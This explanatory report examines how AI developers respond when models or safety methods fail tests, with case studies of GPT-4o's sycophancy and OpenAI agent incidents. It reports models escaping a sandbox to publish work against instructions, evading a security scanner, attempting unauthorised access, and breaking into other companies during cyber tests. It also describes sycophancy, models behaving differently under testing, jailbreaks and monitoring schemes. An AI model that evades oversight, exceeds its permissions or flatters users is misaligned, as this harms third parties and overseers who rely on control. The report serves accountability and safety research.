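# What AI developers do after a model or safety method fails a test, and what predicts withdrawal

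## How AI systems are tested and who acts on the results

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind train general-purpose AI models and sell access to them. They test the models for dangerous abilities and bad behaviour, and test the protections they build around the models. A *negative evaluation* is a test result that counts against a claim that a model is safe enough or that a protection works. With few exceptions, the company that trained the model decides how to respond to it.

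The companies that matter most here are the *frontier developers*, which train the most capable models. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines frontier models as those whose performance is no more than a year behind the best.

### From training to release

A language model first learns to predict text by training on a very large body of writing. Developers then refine it by rewarding and correcting its answers, a stage called post-training. According to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news summary of that year's international scientific assessment, gains in ability come increasingly from this stage. A model can therefore change considerably late in development, and a test of an early version may be a poor guide to the later one.

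During training, the developer saves successive versions of the model, called checkpoints. Staff often use a checkpoint inside the company to write code or run experiments long before any customer sees it. The developer then releases the model publicly, sometimes to a few customers first, and keeps changing the product afterwards.

Tests can happen at any of these points, but until recently outside testers often saw only the final checkpoint, shortly before launch, according to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Apollo, which specialises in testing models for deception, thinks this is too late. Its example is a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Apollo argues that no test of a finished model could have caught this,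 because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo was preparing to do earlier testing itself, so it had a stake in the argument, but its point about timing seems right.

A similar problem arises after launch. Brundage and colleagues point out that developers often update a system without giving outside testers a chance to retest it, so it is unknown how long the earlier result stays valid.

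### Safety methods and how to test them

A *safety method* is anything a developer relies on to reduce harm from a model. Suppose someone asks a chatbot to help him get into his ex-girlfriend's email account. The model will probably decline because the developer rewarded it for declining such requests during post-training, which is called refusal training. A separate program, called a filter or "classifier", checks the question and the draft answer and can block either. If the man keeps rewording his request, the company may ban his account based on a monitoring system that counts flagged messages. The developer may also limit access, for instance by offering a version with strong hacking skills only to security firms it has vetted.

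Other methods examine the model rather than the user. Developers look for signs of misbehaviour in the model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes out before its answer. Interpretability researchers look for such signs in the calculations inside the model.

A capability test measures what a model can do. In the email case, testers would take a "helpful-only" version, one without refusal training, and see whether it can break into a practice mail server. A propensity test measures how a model tends to act when nobody has asked it to misbehave, for example whether it lies about a task it failed to finish. A safeguard test measures whether the protections hold up against someone trying to get past them. Such attempts are usually called red-teaming, and Kumari's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* lists misleading instructions, role-play and repeated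 questioning as standard techniques. The most serious flaw a red team can find is a universal jailbreak, a single technique that gets the model to comply with almost any forbidden request.

How a developer should respond depends on which test the model failed, as Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) explain in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*. If a model readily answers dangerous questions but the capability test shows that it has no useful help to give, release may still be defensible, though the developer needs better refusals before its next, stronger model. If the model has dangerous abilities but its refusals hold, the company can perhaps offer it through its own servers, with restrictions, but should not publish the weights (the numbers that make up the model), because anyone who has them can strip out the refusals. If the model has dangerous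 abilities and also readily answers dangerous questions, Bowen and colleagues want stronger safeguards before any release. They surveyed company reports in early 2025 and found that developers rarely tested models both with and without safeguards, so readers often could not tell which of these situations applied.

All of these tests are better at finding faults than at ruling them out. Attackers keep inventing new jailbreaks, so a safeguard test gives only a lower bound on the harm somebody might do. Capability tests can also underestimate a model, because testers may not find the prompts or tools that bring out its full ability. Propensity tests may not show how a model behaves in real use, because some models now distinguish real use from a test and behave differently in each, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*. Kumari reports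 a complaint from Anthropic, in a paper of 13 November 2026, that single-question tests may miss what happens as a conversation develops.

### Who runs the tests

Companies do much of the testing themselves. Their staff have the fullest access to the model and can change it during training.

Developers also bring in specialists. METR, a non-profit, tests how much a model can do on its own, SecureBio looks at biological risks, and firms such as Gray Swan attack safeguards. Developers pay for some of this work and philanthropists pay for the rest. These organizations are small. Brundage and colleagues estimate that around the end of 2025 METR had between 21 and 50 staff and Apollo Research, another evaluator, had 15 to 20. They estimate that the whole field of dedicated safety evaluators, including government bodies, had a few hundred people.

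The British and American governments do a lot of this testing themselves. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has over 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is smaller. UK AISI says its work on safeguards is meant to help governments understand AI's risks and help developers make their systems more secure. Academics and independent researchers also test AI systems, mostly by using the public product as any customer could.

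Most outside testers get "black-box" access: they type in questions and read the answers. Brundage and colleagues write that by the end of 2025, a few pilot projects had let testers see chains of thought or use helpful-only versions, but hardly anyone outside the developers had examined training data or a model's internals. Testers rarely had more than a few weeks, often only days, and had a fraction of the developer's computing budget.

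### System cards, thresholds and the power to stop a release

The public learns of test results mainly from the *system card*, the report a developer publishes with a model. In a typical entry from OpenAI's card for ChatGPT Agent, a 2025 product that carries out tasks on the web, another language model grades Agent's answers for unsafe content. On the standard set of questions, Agent does about as well as an earlier model, o3. The card also includes a harder set that resembles real conversations, and OpenAI warns readers to expect lower scores on it.

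Brundage and colleagues compare system cards to a company's financial statements, which management writes and someone else checks. They find that system cards receive little outside checking, and that reports of this checking are even more limited. Google DeepMind, for example, often mentions outside testers without naming them.

A developer's *safety framework* is its published policy on which safeguards different test results require and which results rule out release. OpenAI's is called the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind's is called the Frontier Safety Framework. These frameworks are built around *thresholds*, which are levels of capability or risk at which specified commitments take effect. For example, a developer might commit to stronger filters and tighter security once a model could give real help to an amateur trying to make a biological weapon. Companies write these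 frameworks themselves and can change them.

A safety threshold is useful only if someone has the authority to act on it. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found that this authority was limited or unclear at several companies. The institute, an advocacy group, had seven outside experts grade nine companies on evidence up to 3 June 2026. OpenAI has an internal Safety Advisory Group, but the company's leadership can override it. At Google DeepMind, it was unclear which internal body could halt a deployment independently of the executives. xAI had no procedure connecting the breach of a threshold to a decision about release, so its thresholds were in effect not binding. No company scored above a B- for its framework. The institute worked from public documents and a company survey and could not verify what the companies told it, so their actual practice may be better or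 worse than the index suggests.

### When the tester and the decider want different things

An executive deciding on a release has to weigh a bad test result against a launch date, a competitor and a revenue target. Brundage and colleagues call this a structural conflict of interest, because the same company is trying to be fast and first while judging whether its own product is too risky to sell. Safety teams can be pressured to narrow a test's scope or sign off early. Even without pressure, people who work closely together come to share assumptions and stop voicing doubts. The paper cites the Boeing 737 MAX as a cautionary case, in which the manufacturer did too much of its own certification and commercial pressure overrode safety concerns.

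Their remedy is auditing, in which outsiders with deep access to confidential information verify a developer's safety claims and judge its practices against a standard. An auditor who works with several companies can also compare them and pass on what works, and customers and insurers get better evidence than the developer's word. The proposal has four levels of assurance. The lowest matches the best current practice, and they recommend it for all frontier developers, with the second level as a near-term goal for the leading few. At the highest level, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, but nobody yet knows how to do the top two levels in practice. Several co-authors work at METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, organisations that would get more work if auditing were widely adopted.

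Outside evaluators have conflicting incentives too, because one who publishes a damaging result may not get access to the next model. Brundage and colleagues cite Enron, the energy company that collapsed in an accounting scandal. It paid its auditor about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting, which gave the auditor a strong reason to keep the client happy. To prevent such conflicts, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, proposes that developers not own or govern their evaluators or do other significant business with them. It also proposes that evaluators keep full editorial control and refuse any payment that depends on what they find.

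In September 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". On 16 November the company named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as evaluators. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as saying that they will get checkpoints, source code, training data and discussions with engineers, depending on what each evaluation needs. But Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI selects which staff Apollo may speak to and can withhold information for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty.

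Sydney Von Arx of the safety research group Nightingale complained in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such arrangements, that it expects to deepen them, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the programme and considers the partners credible, but says it does not meet Altman's pledge. This judgement seems fair, because the access goes well beyond what most outside testers had a year earlier, but OpenAI still controls much of what the assessors see.

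### What outside testing has changed so far

Brundage and colleagues say there is already evidence that outside testing works, because the British and American institutes found safety problems that developers fixed before release. The company accounts they cite are more mixed about the timing. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that government testers found weaknesses in the company's filters "both before and after deployment". One universal jailbreak led Anthropic to restructure the safeguard instead of fixing only that vulnerability.

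OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) describes two testing efforts. UK AISI began attacking OpenAI's biological safeguards in May 2025 and continued through the launches of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. It produced more than a dozen detailed reports, some of which led OpenAI to change the product, its enforcement or how it trained its filters. CAISI had early access to ChatGPT Agent but attacked it after release. It found two vulnerabilities and combined them with a method of hijacking the agent. The attack worked about half the time and could have let an intruder take over the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day.

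The clearest case of repair before launch is OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent. The trade publication VentureBeat reports that 16 researchers with doctorates relevant to biosafety submitted 110 attacks on it, that 16 of the attacks exceeded OpenAI's internal risk thresholds, and that engineers made fixes before the product launched.

Outside testing does get things repaired, sometimes in time. It is harder to say how often, because the evidence comes largely from companies that choose what to publish, and they are unlikely to publicize a finding they ignored. The reported findings are also mostly holes in safeguards, which engineers can often close without giving up the product, and none of the accounts describes a finding that stopped a launch. A result that casts doubt on the whole model, or on a method the company depends on, is much harder to respond to. The developer might withdraw the model or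 method, repair it, restrict it, carry on as before, or change the rule it broke. The next question is which of these developers do, and whether anyone can predict it.

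## How to establish what failed and what the developer did

Counting how often developers withdraw models requires agreement on what happened in each case, which company announcements often leave unclear. A developer may say it has retired a model but keep selling it to programmers, or it may pull a faulty update and return to an earlier version with much the same fault. Four steps clear up most of the confusion: establishing what the test measured, asking whether the test could be wrong, classifying the response, and looking for a re-test. GPT-4o, the default model for most ChatGPT users until August 2025, is a good case to practise on because OpenAI published a detailed account of its own mistake and journalists later added to it.

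### Write down the claim, the pass mark and the version

The first step is to identify the claim that the test bore on, in the developer's own words. For example, OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document describing how the company wants its models to behave, discourages sycophancy. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes sycophancy as the single-minded pursuit of human approval, especially through flattery and agreement. If ChatGPT tells a user that his hopeless business plan is brilliant, that counts against the Model Spec's claim, but not against a claim that ChatGPT won't help anyone build a weapon. A company that says its model passed its safety tests may be right about weapons without ever having tested for sycophancy.

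The next step is to find the pass mark, the minimum passing score the developer set before the test. Without one, the developer can see the result first and then decide that it was good enough. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, point out that Anthropic and OpenAI both publish figures on how much of their research AI now does, but neither has proposed a level at which it would impose limits. They suggest an audit in which staff explain their work to independent examiners without help from AI. If the grade falls below a set minimum, the staff pause development of that work and any release that depends on it until they have fixed the problem. This is only a proposal, and the audit would test people rather than models, but everyone would know beforehand what counted as a fail and what would follow. Where a developer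 has set no pass mark, the record should say "none" and note who decided that the result was acceptable.

The next step is to identify which version the testers used and whether the developer released that same version, because one name can cover many models. OpenAI sells GPT-4o through its API, which lets other companies' software send questions to a model. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, its list of retired and retiring products, the API has offered dated copies called snapshots, the first from May 2024. In ChatGPT, the company kept altering the model. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness in about a year. Programmers who wanted the ChatGPT version could use a separate product, chatgpt-4o-latest, to which OpenAI added the March 2025 update. So "GPT-4o is sycophantic" can be true of one version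 and false of another. If the tested and released versions differ, the result is indirect evidence about the model that customers have.

### Ask whether the test could be wrong

A bad result can be a false alarm and a good result can be false comfort, so the same checks apply to both.

The number of test runs matters because language models generate text partly at random, so the same question can get a safe answer once and an unsafe answer the next time. One failure in ten independent runs shows that the model can fail, but it is compatible with a true failure rate anywhere from about 0.3% to 45%, at the usual 95% confidence level.

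Establishing what failed includes checking whether the test conditions were realistic. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, reports that psychiatrists at Stanford and the organisation Common Sense Media compared GPT-4o with its successor, GPT-5. GPT-5 was better at detecting mental health problems but could not pick up harmful patterns that developed over many messages. Tests that used only single questions would have missed this weakness.

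A good result is weaker evidence if the model could tell that it was being tested. A bad result is harder to dismiss on these grounds, although a model may sometimes play along with an obviously staged scenario. To check whether the model could tell, testers can search its chain of thought for remarks about testing and compare the test with conversations from real use.

The meaning of a test result depends on whether the testers examined the model before or after the developer added safeguards. Bowen and colleagues cite Meta, which reported that it had not detected "a meaningful uplift in malicious actor abilities" from its Llama 3.1 model but did not say which version it had tested. In a separate study of hacking skills, Meta described some tests as "without guardrails", yet the models still refused requests, so some safeguards evidently remained. A refusal can look like inability, so a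 developer that treats such a score as a measure of the model's full ability will underestimate the danger.

Developers sometimes reject a bad result because of one of these flaws. That may be fair, but it is worth checking whether the same developer accepted a good result from the same test.

### Classify the response and date it

A developer can respond to a negative evaluation in six ways:

- **Withdrawal:** it stops offering or using the model or method.
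- **Withdrawal of the claim:** it keeps using the thing but no longer says that it does what was claimed.
- **Revision:** it changes the model or method in answer to the result and uses it again.
- **Restriction:** it continues for fewer people, for fewer purposes or under added safeguards.
- **Continued use:** it carries on with no change that answers the result.
- **Changed rule:** it alters the rule that the result broke.

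These labels describe what a developer did, not whether it was right to do so. One case often includes several responses, so each decision needs its own label, for each version and each way the developer sells it. Most decisions are easy to label, but some are borderline.

OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026 but leave the API unchanged. OpenAI's page for programmers gives 14 January 2027 as the shutdown date for the last two GPT-4o snapshots. The February removal was a withdrawal for people who used the app but a restriction for the model as a whole, and a careful record includes both. A developer can also remove a model from the API while keeping it in the app. In November 2025, OpenAI told programmers that chatgpt-4o-latest would leave the API, and a spokesperson stressed to VentureBeat that the timetable applied only there. GPT-4o stayed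 in ChatGPT for the time being.

*Withdrawal or revision?* In June 2025 OpenAI rolled back a version of o4-mini, one of its smaller models, less than a week after deploying it, because automated monitoring had detected a rise in content flags. This counts as the withdrawal of an update rather than of a model, because customers could still use o4-mini. It would have been a revision if OpenAI had changed the update and released it again.

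*Revision or continued use?* Developers change their products constantly, mostly for reasons unrelated to a failed test, so a change counts as a revision only if it addresses the failure. For example, on 12 May 2025, two weeks after it withdrew a sycophantic update to GPT-4o, OpenAI improved the model's instructions so that it would use the image generator when a user wanted a picture. That change doesn't count as a revision because it didn't address the sycophancy.

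OpenAI's decision to restore GPT-4o in August 2025, after briefly removing it, is better labelled "continued use" than "restriction". Tom's Guide's *OpenAI's Sam Altman brings back GPT-4o and boosts GPT-5 limits* reported that only paying customers got the model back. Fewer people had it than before, but OpenAI selected them by whether they paid, and paying for ChatGPT does not make anyone less vulnerable to it.

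A developer can withdraw a claim about a model's safety while keeping the model in use. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who had discussed suicide with ChatGPT before he killed himself, sued OpenAI. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI then acknowledged that its safety guardrails could "degrade" in long conversations and said it was working on improvements. ChatGPT stayed in service. This counts as a partial withdrawal because OpenAI stopped claiming that its safeguards hold in long conversations. If it had said nothing, the case would count simply as continued use.

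When a developer relaxes a rule and gives a repair as the reason, the case could be labelled a changed rule or a revision. OpenAI did this with adult content. In 2021, after worries about people who became attached to chatbot companions, it banned developers from using its models for such content. In October 2025, Sam Altman said that the company had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues", and it planned to allow erotic conversations for adults. A test of the repair helps show which label fits better. If the developer offers none, the case counts as a changed rule.

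The main difficulty is telling withdrawal over a bad result from ordinary retirement, because developers retire old models all the time. OpenAI's *Deprecations* lists dozens of retired models, with reasons such as declining use and making it easier for customers to choose. A removal counts as a response to a bad result only if something connects the two, such as a stated reason, internal discussions or unusual haste. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model, "unless safety or compliance concerns require a faster timeline". A much shorter notice period is therefore a reason to look more closely, but it doesn't by itself prove that a bad result led to the removal.

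Finally, it helps to record when the developer learned of the problem, when it decided what to do, and when it told the public. A long gap between the first two dates suggests somebody resisted or doubted the finding. A long gap before disclosure means customers were using the product without knowing what the developer knew. The order of events also matters, because a developer that changed its rule before the test cannot have been responding to the result.

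### Look for a re-test

The only way to know whether a revision worked is to rerun the failed test on the revised version or run a new test of the same kind on it. A pass may still be weaker evidence than it seems.

Suppose that the revised model gets through 100 independent runs without a single failure. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of this happening is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

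(1 − p)¹⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/100) ≈ 0.03

A model that passes all 100 runs of a test could still have a failure rate of about 3%. Dividing 3 by the number of clean runs gives this approximate upper bound, so lowering it to 1% takes about 300 clean runs. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the April 2025 update, puts ChatGPT's audience at 500 million people a week. If each of them met the tested situation once, a 3% failure rate would mean 15 million failures.

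Passing a re-test is especially weak evidence of a fix if the original fault was rare. A model that fails 2% of the time will pass 100 runs in a row about 13% of the time, even if the developer has changed nothing. The runs also have to be independent, because 100 slight rewordings of one question mostly show how the model handles that question.

A developer that keeps testing until it gets a pass, and reports only the pass, can clear a version that hasn't improved. Suppose such a version has a 20% chance of passing each test by luck. Over five independent tries, the chance that it passes at least once is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%, so anyone assessing a reported pass needs to know how many attempts there were. If the rule is that a model must pass both of its first two tries, the chance of passing by luck is only 4%.

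In practice, attempts on nearly identical versions are not fully independent, which lowers the 67%. But a developer that trains the model on the questions it failed can make a pass much more likely, so a fresh test is better than the old one. Bodkin and colleagues would let work resume only after someone has verified the fix. A unit that failed repeatedly would lose its authority to release products and have to roll back the affected ones.

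### The April 2025 update to GPT-4o

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out a new version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT. In its release notes, OpenAI said the model was "better at guiding conversations toward productive outcomes". Users found that it flattered them absurdly. One asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential.

OpenAI attributes the problem to training. In post-training, the company rates the model's answers using several "reward signals", and for this update it added one based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Users sometimes favour answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy. Fortune (2025) reports another explanation from a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator.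 He claimed to have extracted the system prompt, the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives before a conversation, and found wording that could have caused the flattery. OpenAI changed the prompt first and says that this reduced much of the harm, but it replaced the whole model the next day, which fits better with a fault in the training.

The claim at stake is in OpenAI's Model Spec. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Fortune that the spec had an entire section on how the model should not be sycophantic. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, so there was no pass mark. Its safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users, and it used its tests of problems such as deception mainly to track progress. OpenAI could have tested for sycophancy, since Anthropic had developed a test for it in 2022, as Hill and Valentino-DeVries report.

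Before each launch, experienced OpenAI staff talk to the new model in what the company calls a "vibe check", and this time some of them said that the model "felt" slightly off. But the model had done well in automated tests and in an A/B test, in which a small number of users try the new version and the company compares their ratings and habits with everyone else's. OpenAI says that it had to choose between the staff's concerns and the test results, and launched because users had liked the model. It now calls this "the wrong call".

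Accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI says that its hands-on testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some were more concerned about tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries, whose newspaper interviewed more than 40 current and former employees, report that the team in charge of ChatGPT's tone thought the new version, known internally as HH, was too eager to validate users and keep them talking. Three employees said the team created a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy. Both accounts could be literally true if the formal test notes never used the word. But if the employees are right, the people who decided on the launch had a clearer warning than OpenAI's account suggests, and the company has an obvious interest in making the warning sound milder.

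The expert check was a generally weak test, with few testers and no scoring, but the A/B test was worse at detecting sycophancy. People tend to like being flattered, so a sycophantic model could be expected to do well. According to four employees, people who tried HH were also more likely to return to ChatGPT every day, and OpenAI was using that measure to judge its success. These results were good evidence that users liked HH, but could not show whether they liked it for a bad reason. OpenAI went ahead with the launch without making a change that addressed the experts' doubts, so its response to the pre-launch warning counts as continued use.

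That response lasted three days. By Sunday 27 April OpenAI had concluded from early use and user feedback that the model was not behaving as it should, and late that night it changed the system prompt. On Monday 28 April it began returning ChatGPT to an earlier version, which took about 24 hours. It disclosed the rollback in its release notes on 29 April and published a longer account on 2 May. The prompt change counts as a revision and the rollback as a withdrawal of the update. The only missing date is when the testers first raised doubts.

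OpenAI gave safety reasons for the reversal, saying that the model could validate doubts, fuel anger and encourage impulsive actions, with possible effects on mental health. But the model's flattery was also annoying and had publicly embarrassed the company, so it is difficult to say how much each consideration mattered. The main change since the launch decision was that the complaints now came from the public.

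The rollback also did less than it appeared to. OpenAI restored a version from late March, known internally as GG. It described GG as having "more balanced responses", but Altman wrote at the time that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI did not want to go back further because it would have lost gains in maths, science and coding. So OpenAI dropped HH for safety reasons, but product concerns limited how far back it went. Its two posts on the episode give no sycophancy scores for either version, so the entry for a re-test is blank.

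OpenAI also changed a rule, making it stricter. It promised to treat behaviour problems, including deception and personality, as grounds for blocking a launch even when user metrics look good, and to add sycophancy tests to its launch process. It planned an extra phase of testing with volunteers. These commitments applied to future launches and did not improve GG.

### GPT-4o's removal, return and retirement

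OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. A blog post by the programmer Simon Willison, *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* (2025), quotes that day's release notes, which list GPT-4o among the older models OpenAI would retire. A spokesperson gave VentureBeat a product reason, saying that GPT-5 would replace the others "so users don't have to pick depending on each task". The removal probably made ChatGPT safer, since GPT-5 was less validating and pushed back against delusional thinking. But that does not show that OpenAI acted for safety, so this removal should not count as a withdrawal after a negative evaluation.

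Users protested at once, and some said they had cancelled their subscriptions, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations*. On 8 August, in a post that Willison reproduced, Altman announced that Plus subscribers could keep using GPT-4o. He added that OpenAI would "watch usage" as it considered how long to keep older models. On 12 August (date from SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI restores GPT-4o access in ChatGPT after user complaints*, 2025), he announced that all paying users would have GPT-4o available by default, VentureBeat reported, and promised "plenty of notice" if OpenAI ever removed it again.

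OpenAI's reasons for bringing GPT-4o back were also about the product. Altman admitted that OpenAI had underestimated how attached people were to some of GPT-4o's qualities, according to Thurrott's *OpenAI Brings Back its GPT-4o Model to ChatGPT Following GPT-5 Criticism*. OpenAI later explained that some subscribers had wanted more time to move their creative work to another model and had preferred GPT-4o's warmth. That warmth was close to the quality that had caused the trouble in April. Around the same time, Altman said that people's attachment to particular models made him uneasy, so he brought the model back despite having seen the safety question.

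On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. Some business and education customers could keep using it in custom versions of ChatGPT until 3 April, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. The company said that newer models had the personality and creative features people had missed, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. It did not say what total that percentage was based on. OpenAI had restored the model only for paying customers, so if the 0.1% is a share of all ChatGPT users, the share among people who could select GPT-4o was higher.

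The announcement gave no safety reason. But OpenAI officials said in internal meetings that they were scrapping GPT-4o partly because the company found it difficult to contain the model's potential for harm, according to a Wall Street Journal article carried by the Greek newspaper To Vima. The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much* contrasts this with the official explanation of falling traffic. By then OpenAI was facing lawsuits over suicides and delusions among users, and Silberling (2026) wrote in *OpenAI removes access to sycophancy-prone GPT-4o model* that GPT-4o was still the company's highest-scoring model for sycophancy.

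OpenAI probably retired GPT-4o for both safety and product reasons. The safety problem had existed for at least nine months, and OpenAI kept the model for most of that time, so the problem cannot have been enough by itself. By January, so few people were choosing GPT-4o that the company had little to lose by removing it. A count of withdrawals after bad results should include the April rollback as the withdrawal of an update, although live use rather than a pre-launch test prompted it. The count should list the February 2026 retirement as uncertain, because the product reason is on the record but the safety reason rests on one newspaper's reporting.

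The API needs a separate entry. The two snapshots that OpenAI was still selling in the autumn of 2026 date from August and November 2024, before either of the sycophantic updates of 2025, so programmers who bought them did not get the version that failed. OpenAI had already removed chatgpt-4o-latest from the API on 17 February 2026, on a schedule it had announced the previous November. On 14 October 2026 it gave notice that it would shut down the two remaining snapshots in January 2027. This was more likely part of a general retirement of old models than a response to a safety problem, because GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini got the same notice on the same day and OpenAI gave no reason for any of them. The short notice might still suggest that OpenAI was using its policy's exception for safety, since it gave three months' warning and the policy otherwise promises six.

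## Models delayed, restricted or cancelled after bad test results

OpenAI never gave a public safety reason for retiring GPT-4o. In 2026, however, it stopped work on several newer models and publicly cited their behaviour or capabilities as the reason. Most of these models were agents, and the usual complaint was that they took unauthorised actions. In nearly every case OpenAI stopped one activity, such as a launch or a training run, and continued others, so the "pause" or "cancellation" reported in a headline tends to be narrower than it sounds.

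### OpenAI's long-horizon model

In May 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős about distances between points. The company had trained the model to work alone for very long periods and allowed some monitored internal use. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the model then misbehaved in ways that the company's pre-deployment tests had missed.

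In one case the model was working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. It was told to post its results only on Slack, but it followed the contest's rules, which said to publish them on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. After about an hour, it found a weakness in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to keep it away from outside systems, and published its work. Earlier models had given up when the sandbox blocked them. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other contestants had already seen it, and six later record-setting entries cite it, including one from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. The leak did no obvious harm, but OpenAI could not undo it.

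In another case, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem it was supposed to solve itself. A security scanner blocked it, but the model got around the scanner and wrote in its reasoning that it was doing so. OpenAI concluded that checking actions one at a time is not enough, because each step can look acceptable while the whole sequence produces a result no one would approve.

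OpenAI paused internal use of the model. It does not say who decided this or how long the pause lasted. In the meantime, it wrote new tests based on the failures and trained the model to keep track of its instructions over long tasks. It also built a monitor that reviews the whole course of a task and can halt it. OpenAI then restored limited access for staff, which had been in place for several weeks by 20 July.

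Before restoring access, OpenAI reran a small set of tasks in which the model had misbehaved, this time with the new safeguards. OpenAI says the safeguards caught "considerably more" of the bad actions and that everything they missed was low in severity. One of the low-severity cases was a command that would have shut down every process the model had permission to stop on that machine, and it failed only because it timed out. In another, the model tried without good reason to get into other employees' computing environments, but did not succeed. These ratings seem to reflect the damage done more than what the model attempted, and a stricter judge might have rated both cases higher.

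The re-test was modest evidence for other reasons too. OpenAI gives no figures, it had designed the safeguards around these same failures, and it acknowledges that the model does not always misbehave again when staff rerun a task. OpenAI also says it has seen no serious circumvention since restoring access. This is more informative because it covers new tasks, but OpenAI can report only what its monitoring detects. The case counts as a temporary withdrawal, followed by a revision and a restriction.

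### The Hugging Face break-in and the training pauses

OpenAI published that account on 20 July and announced the next day that its models had broken into Hugging Face. According to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, Hugging Face had detected the intrusion a week earlier, and OpenAI traced it to its own AI, which had used stolen credentials and a previously unknown flaw in Hugging Face's servers. Digital Trends' *OpenAI cancels its next AI model because it couldn't be trusted* reports that hundreds of OpenAI's internal agents took part while running a cybersecurity test.

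The incident was strong evidence against the safety claims that OpenAI could contain its agents during a test and that the agents would stay within their task. It was not a failed test in the narrow sense, because the test was meant to measure hacking skill.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says that, judging by tests the company ran afterwards, the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the break-in. If so, the company already had adequate protection but had not applied it to this kind of internal work. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) is consistent with this, explaining that the company mainly monitored internal deployments and its largest training runs, and did not monitor every run in which a model used tools.

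Immediately after the incident, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research computing clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It soon restored a more limited way of running code, then reviewed the remaining work item by item to decide what could resume. It also paused reinforcement learning, the part of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold until 28 August, and on 1 September OpenAI was still holding back some smaller experiments. Smaller-scale training continued under stricter controls. The pauses did not cover models that customers were already using.

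OpenAI tightened its rules for internal work before restarting. Automated detectors now check the model's internal activity as it generates text and pass anything suspicious to more thorough automated investigators. If these find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, they page the safety, security and research teams. Staff are then expected to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. This puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue, unlike when OpenAI launched the sycophantic version of GPT-4o despite its testers' doubts. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models.

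Anthropic had a similar problem. On 30 July it announced that a staff review of 141,000 test runs had found that Claude had hacked three organisations. In mid-August the company said that it did not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) presented this as a public split with OpenAI, whose chief executive had just written that the company always said it would act if capabilities outran safety. The companies differed less in practice. On 31 August Anthropic disclosed that it had halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. Both companies therefore stopped the activities closest to the failure, though OpenAI stopped more.

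Models from Google and Meta also broke into other companies during cybersecurity tests. According to KTVU, the break-ins by Google's models happened in May 2026, but Google did not report them until 18 September, after the *Wall Street Journal* asked about them.

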